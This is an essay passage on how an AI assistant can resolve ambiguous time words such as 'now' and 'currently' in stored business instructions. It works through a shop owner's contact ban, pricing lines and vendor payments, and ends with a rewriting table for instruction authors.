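Suppose the owner writes this about a customer, Dana, on 3 March 2025, and in November 2026 the assistant is about to send a newsletter that would normally go to her. If "now" refers to writing time, the ban covered a short period around 3 March 2025 and ended long ago. If "now" refers to execution time, it means whatever moment the assistant is about to contact Dana, so the ban never ends. A prohibition has no single execution time, because the assistant is carrying it out for as long as it doesn't contact her.

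Reading "now" as the time of writing gives the assistant more freedom here but less in the case of the higher refund limit, so an assistant can't stay safe by always choosing the same anchor. A memory system that replaced "now" with "3 March 2025" when it saved the note could lift the ban without anyone having decided to.

The wording slightly favours a temporary ban, since the owner could have left out "now" if she meant forever. But how long the ban should last depends on her reason, which she didn't write down. If Dana was at a funeral, the ban is over. If Dana's lawyer had told the shop to stop writing, the owner probably meant "from now on".

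Anthropic wants Claude to follow an unexplained restriction if there is plausibly a legitimate business reason for it, as a new employee would. That advice fits this case because leaving Dana off one mailing list does little harm, while the shop can't take back an email that breaks a legal agreement. The assistant should leave Dana out and tell the owner that it did. If the email were a recall notice for a machine that might catch fire, not telling Dana could be the worse mistake, and the assistant should contact the owner urgently or find someone else who can warn Dana.

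The owner may later give an order that conflicts with the ban on contacting Dana. Suppose she writes in November, "Email Dana the invoice." The Model Spec covers a similar situation, in which a user has asked the model to stop them from ordering sweets on impulse. According to thezvi, if the user later asks for a lava cake and says that the request overrides the earlier one, the model orders it. If the user just asks for the cake, the model checks first. The shop's assistant could likewise ask once whether the ban still applies.

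thezvi objects that people should be able to bind themselves more firmly than this. The objection gives some support to writing time. The owner may have written the ban while she was calm because she knew that she might later want to send Dana something angry. But she may also have forgotten about it, and a rule that always protected her earlier decision would make mistakes hard to correct.

### The shop's prompt, line by line

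The shop's original prompt shows how the rules would work in an ordinary customer chat on 20 November 2026:

| Line | By writing time | By execution time | By purpose | Likely cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Recommend the latest model" | a machine from March 2025 | the newest machine | the newest machine, unless the owner was clearing old stock | the customer buys a less suitable machine |
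| "quote the current price" | the March 2025 price | the November 2026 price | the November 2026 price | a low quote leads to a dispute; a high one may lose the sale |
| "mention today's offer" | the offer of 3 March 2025 | the offer of 20 November 2026 | the offer of 20 November 2026 | the shop must honour an old offer or disappoint the customer |
| "We are now closed on Mondays" | a report about March 2025 | a claim about November 2026 | a report about March 2025 that needs checking | the customer misses a chance to visit, or travels to a closed shop |

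Writing time makes sense only for the Monday line, and execution time makes sense only for the other three. The purpose rule works for all four, but so do the usual anchors for orders and reports. Purpose changes the result only if the owner was clearing old stock, so an assistant can read most of this prompt without guessing at her aims.

Asking the owner isn't practical here. Anthropic tells Claude to assume that the operator isn't taking part in the conversation unless the context suggests otherwise, and the customer can't know what the owner meant. Instead, the assistant can say, "Our Monday closing was correct in March 2025, but please check before you travel." The customer then knows how old the information is and can decide whether to phone.

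### A layered procedure

These cases suggest that an assistant could use several kinds of evidence in order:

1. If the instruction gives a date or defines the time word, use that.
2. Otherwise, start with the usual anchor for the word, taking into account whether the line is an order or a report.
3. If that anchor would defeat the instruction's evident aim, try another anchor that people commonly use for the word.
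4. If more than one reading is still plausible, compare what the assistant would do under each. If the actions are the same, go ahead. If they differ but little is at stake, choose the likelier reading and state the assumption. If they differ and a mistake would be serious, do only what all the readings allow and ask about the rest.

The order makes the assistant somewhat more predictable to authors. The assistant would still consider purpose, but an author who wrote a date could expect the assistant to respect it. Most questions about "today" or "latest" would be settled at the second step, where the assistant interprets the same word the same way in the same kind of sentence.

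Explicit dates come first because they leave the least room for the assistant's own preferences, but they don't guarantee a sensible result. The instruction "Quote the prices in the list of 3 March 2025" is clear, but following it in November 2026 may lose the shop money. The assistant can follow it and warn the owner that the list is twenty months old. If it substituted a newer date because it thought she would prefer that, it would be making the kind of private decision that OpenAI warns about.

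The defaults used in the second step are drawn from examples and may be wrong for a particular shop or trade. A default can also fail for a whole type of instruction, such as prohibitions. "Now" in an order usually refers to execution time, but reading "Do not contact Dana now" that way would turn a possibly temporary ban into a permanent one. An assistant should treat prohibitions separately and look for a reason or an end date.

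The last step works only if the assistant detects both readings. In Su and colleagues' experiments, several models' reasoning included the fact that an appointment had passed, but their advice treated it as if it hadn't. A general instruction to "ask when unsure" wouldn't help a model that doesn't detect the ambiguity. For payments, ordinary software could compare the vendor list with the last version the owner approved, and hold invoices from new vendors until she answers.

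#### The cost in interruptions

Some products avoid the problem by requiring the user's approval at execution time. Engadget's *You can now tempt fate and give your banking information to ChatGPT* (2026) describes a payment feature that lets OpenAI's agents prepare purchases but requires the user to approve each one with a security check, such as a fingerprint scan. An old permission therefore can't authorise a new purchase on its own. The approval also creates a record that may help in a dispute.

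For a business, that could mean a lot of approvals. Suppose the shop pays 200 invoices a month and typically adds two new vendors to the list. If the assistant asks about every invoice, the owner gets 200 questions. If it asks only about the first invoice from each new vendor, she gets two, provided it saves her answers and when she gave them. She is also more likely to read two questions carefully than 200.

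The first month would be worse because, at two new vendors a month, an assistant that compared the March 2025 list with the November 2026 list could find about forty at once. It could put them all in one message, with the amounts and due dates, so the owner doesn't have to answer forty separate questions. If she is on holiday, though, the new vendors will have to wait, and some may charge late fees.

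Anthropic considers it a fault to ask more questions than necessary on simple agentic tasks. The Model Spec's example about sweets includes a similar limit. As Clubic explains, the model should question an impulsive order for a chocolate cake, but not an order for cupcakes for a child's class, because the user's ban on impulse buying wasn't meant to cover the cupcakes. An assistant that asked about every order containing sugar would follow the words of the ban but annoy the user with unnecessary questions.

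The assistant can also save the owner time by including the relevant facts in its question. If it asks only "What does 'currently' mean?", she has to work out why it is asking. She can answer in a few seconds if it asks, "Dune joined the vendor list in October 2026, after you wrote the payment instruction. Should I pay its £3,000 invoice?"

### How authors can avoid the problem

Authors can prevent most of these questions by changing a few words:

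| Before | After |
|---|---|
| "Pay the currently approved vendors." | "Pay the vendors on the approved list on the day this runs. Ask me before the first payment to any vendor added after 3 March 2025." |
| "Pay the currently approved vendors", if the owner wants a fixed list | "Pay only the vendors on the approved list as of 3 March 2025." |
| "Follow the latest safety policy." | "Follow the safety policy in force on the day this runs. Ask me before using any permission that the version of 3 March 2025 did not give you." |
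| "Do not contact Dana now." | "Do not contact Dana before 17 March 2025, because of a funeral." |
| "Do not contact Dana now", if the ban has no known end | "Do not contact Dana until I tell you otherwise. Dana's lawyer asked us to stop. Review by 1 September 2025." |
| "Mention today's offer." | "Mention the offer listed for the day of the chat. If there is none, do not mention one." |
| "We are now closed on Mondays." | "As of 3 March 2025, we are closed on Mondays. Review by 1 September 2025." |

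"As of 3 March 2025" works well in reports because it shows how old the information is. In an instruction, it fixes the list or value referred to, so an author should use it only if she wants to exclude later changes. "On the day this runs" is better for prices, offers and other things the assistant should look up afresh. If a task might start late, "on the day this was due to run" prevents a catch-up run on Wednesday morning from reporting Wednesday's orders instead of Tuesday's.

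A "review by" date tells people when to check a line, but the author should also say what happens if nobody does. It is usually safer to let a permission to spend money expire, but to keep a ban on contacting someone and send the owner a reminder. A missed review doesn't change a shop's hours, so for the Monday closing the assistant could keep giving the old hours with their date and advise customers to check.

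The Model Spec has an example of a permission with a time limit. According to Clubic, the model proposes a budget of at most $4,000 and a limit of 24 hours to complete the work before it books a business trip to London. It must stay within both limits even if exceeding them would benefit the user. The shop owner could similarly write "You may approve refunds up to £200 until 31 March 2025" instead of "You may now approve refunds up to £200". An assistant that found the line in November 2026 could then tell that the permission had expired.

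A short reason is useful even when an instruction includes a date. If an assistant knows that it shouldn't contact Dana before 17 March because of a funeral, and the funeral is postponed, it can see that the date may need to change and ask the owner. Review dates should be calendar dates too, because anyone who reads "review in six months" has to find out when it was written.
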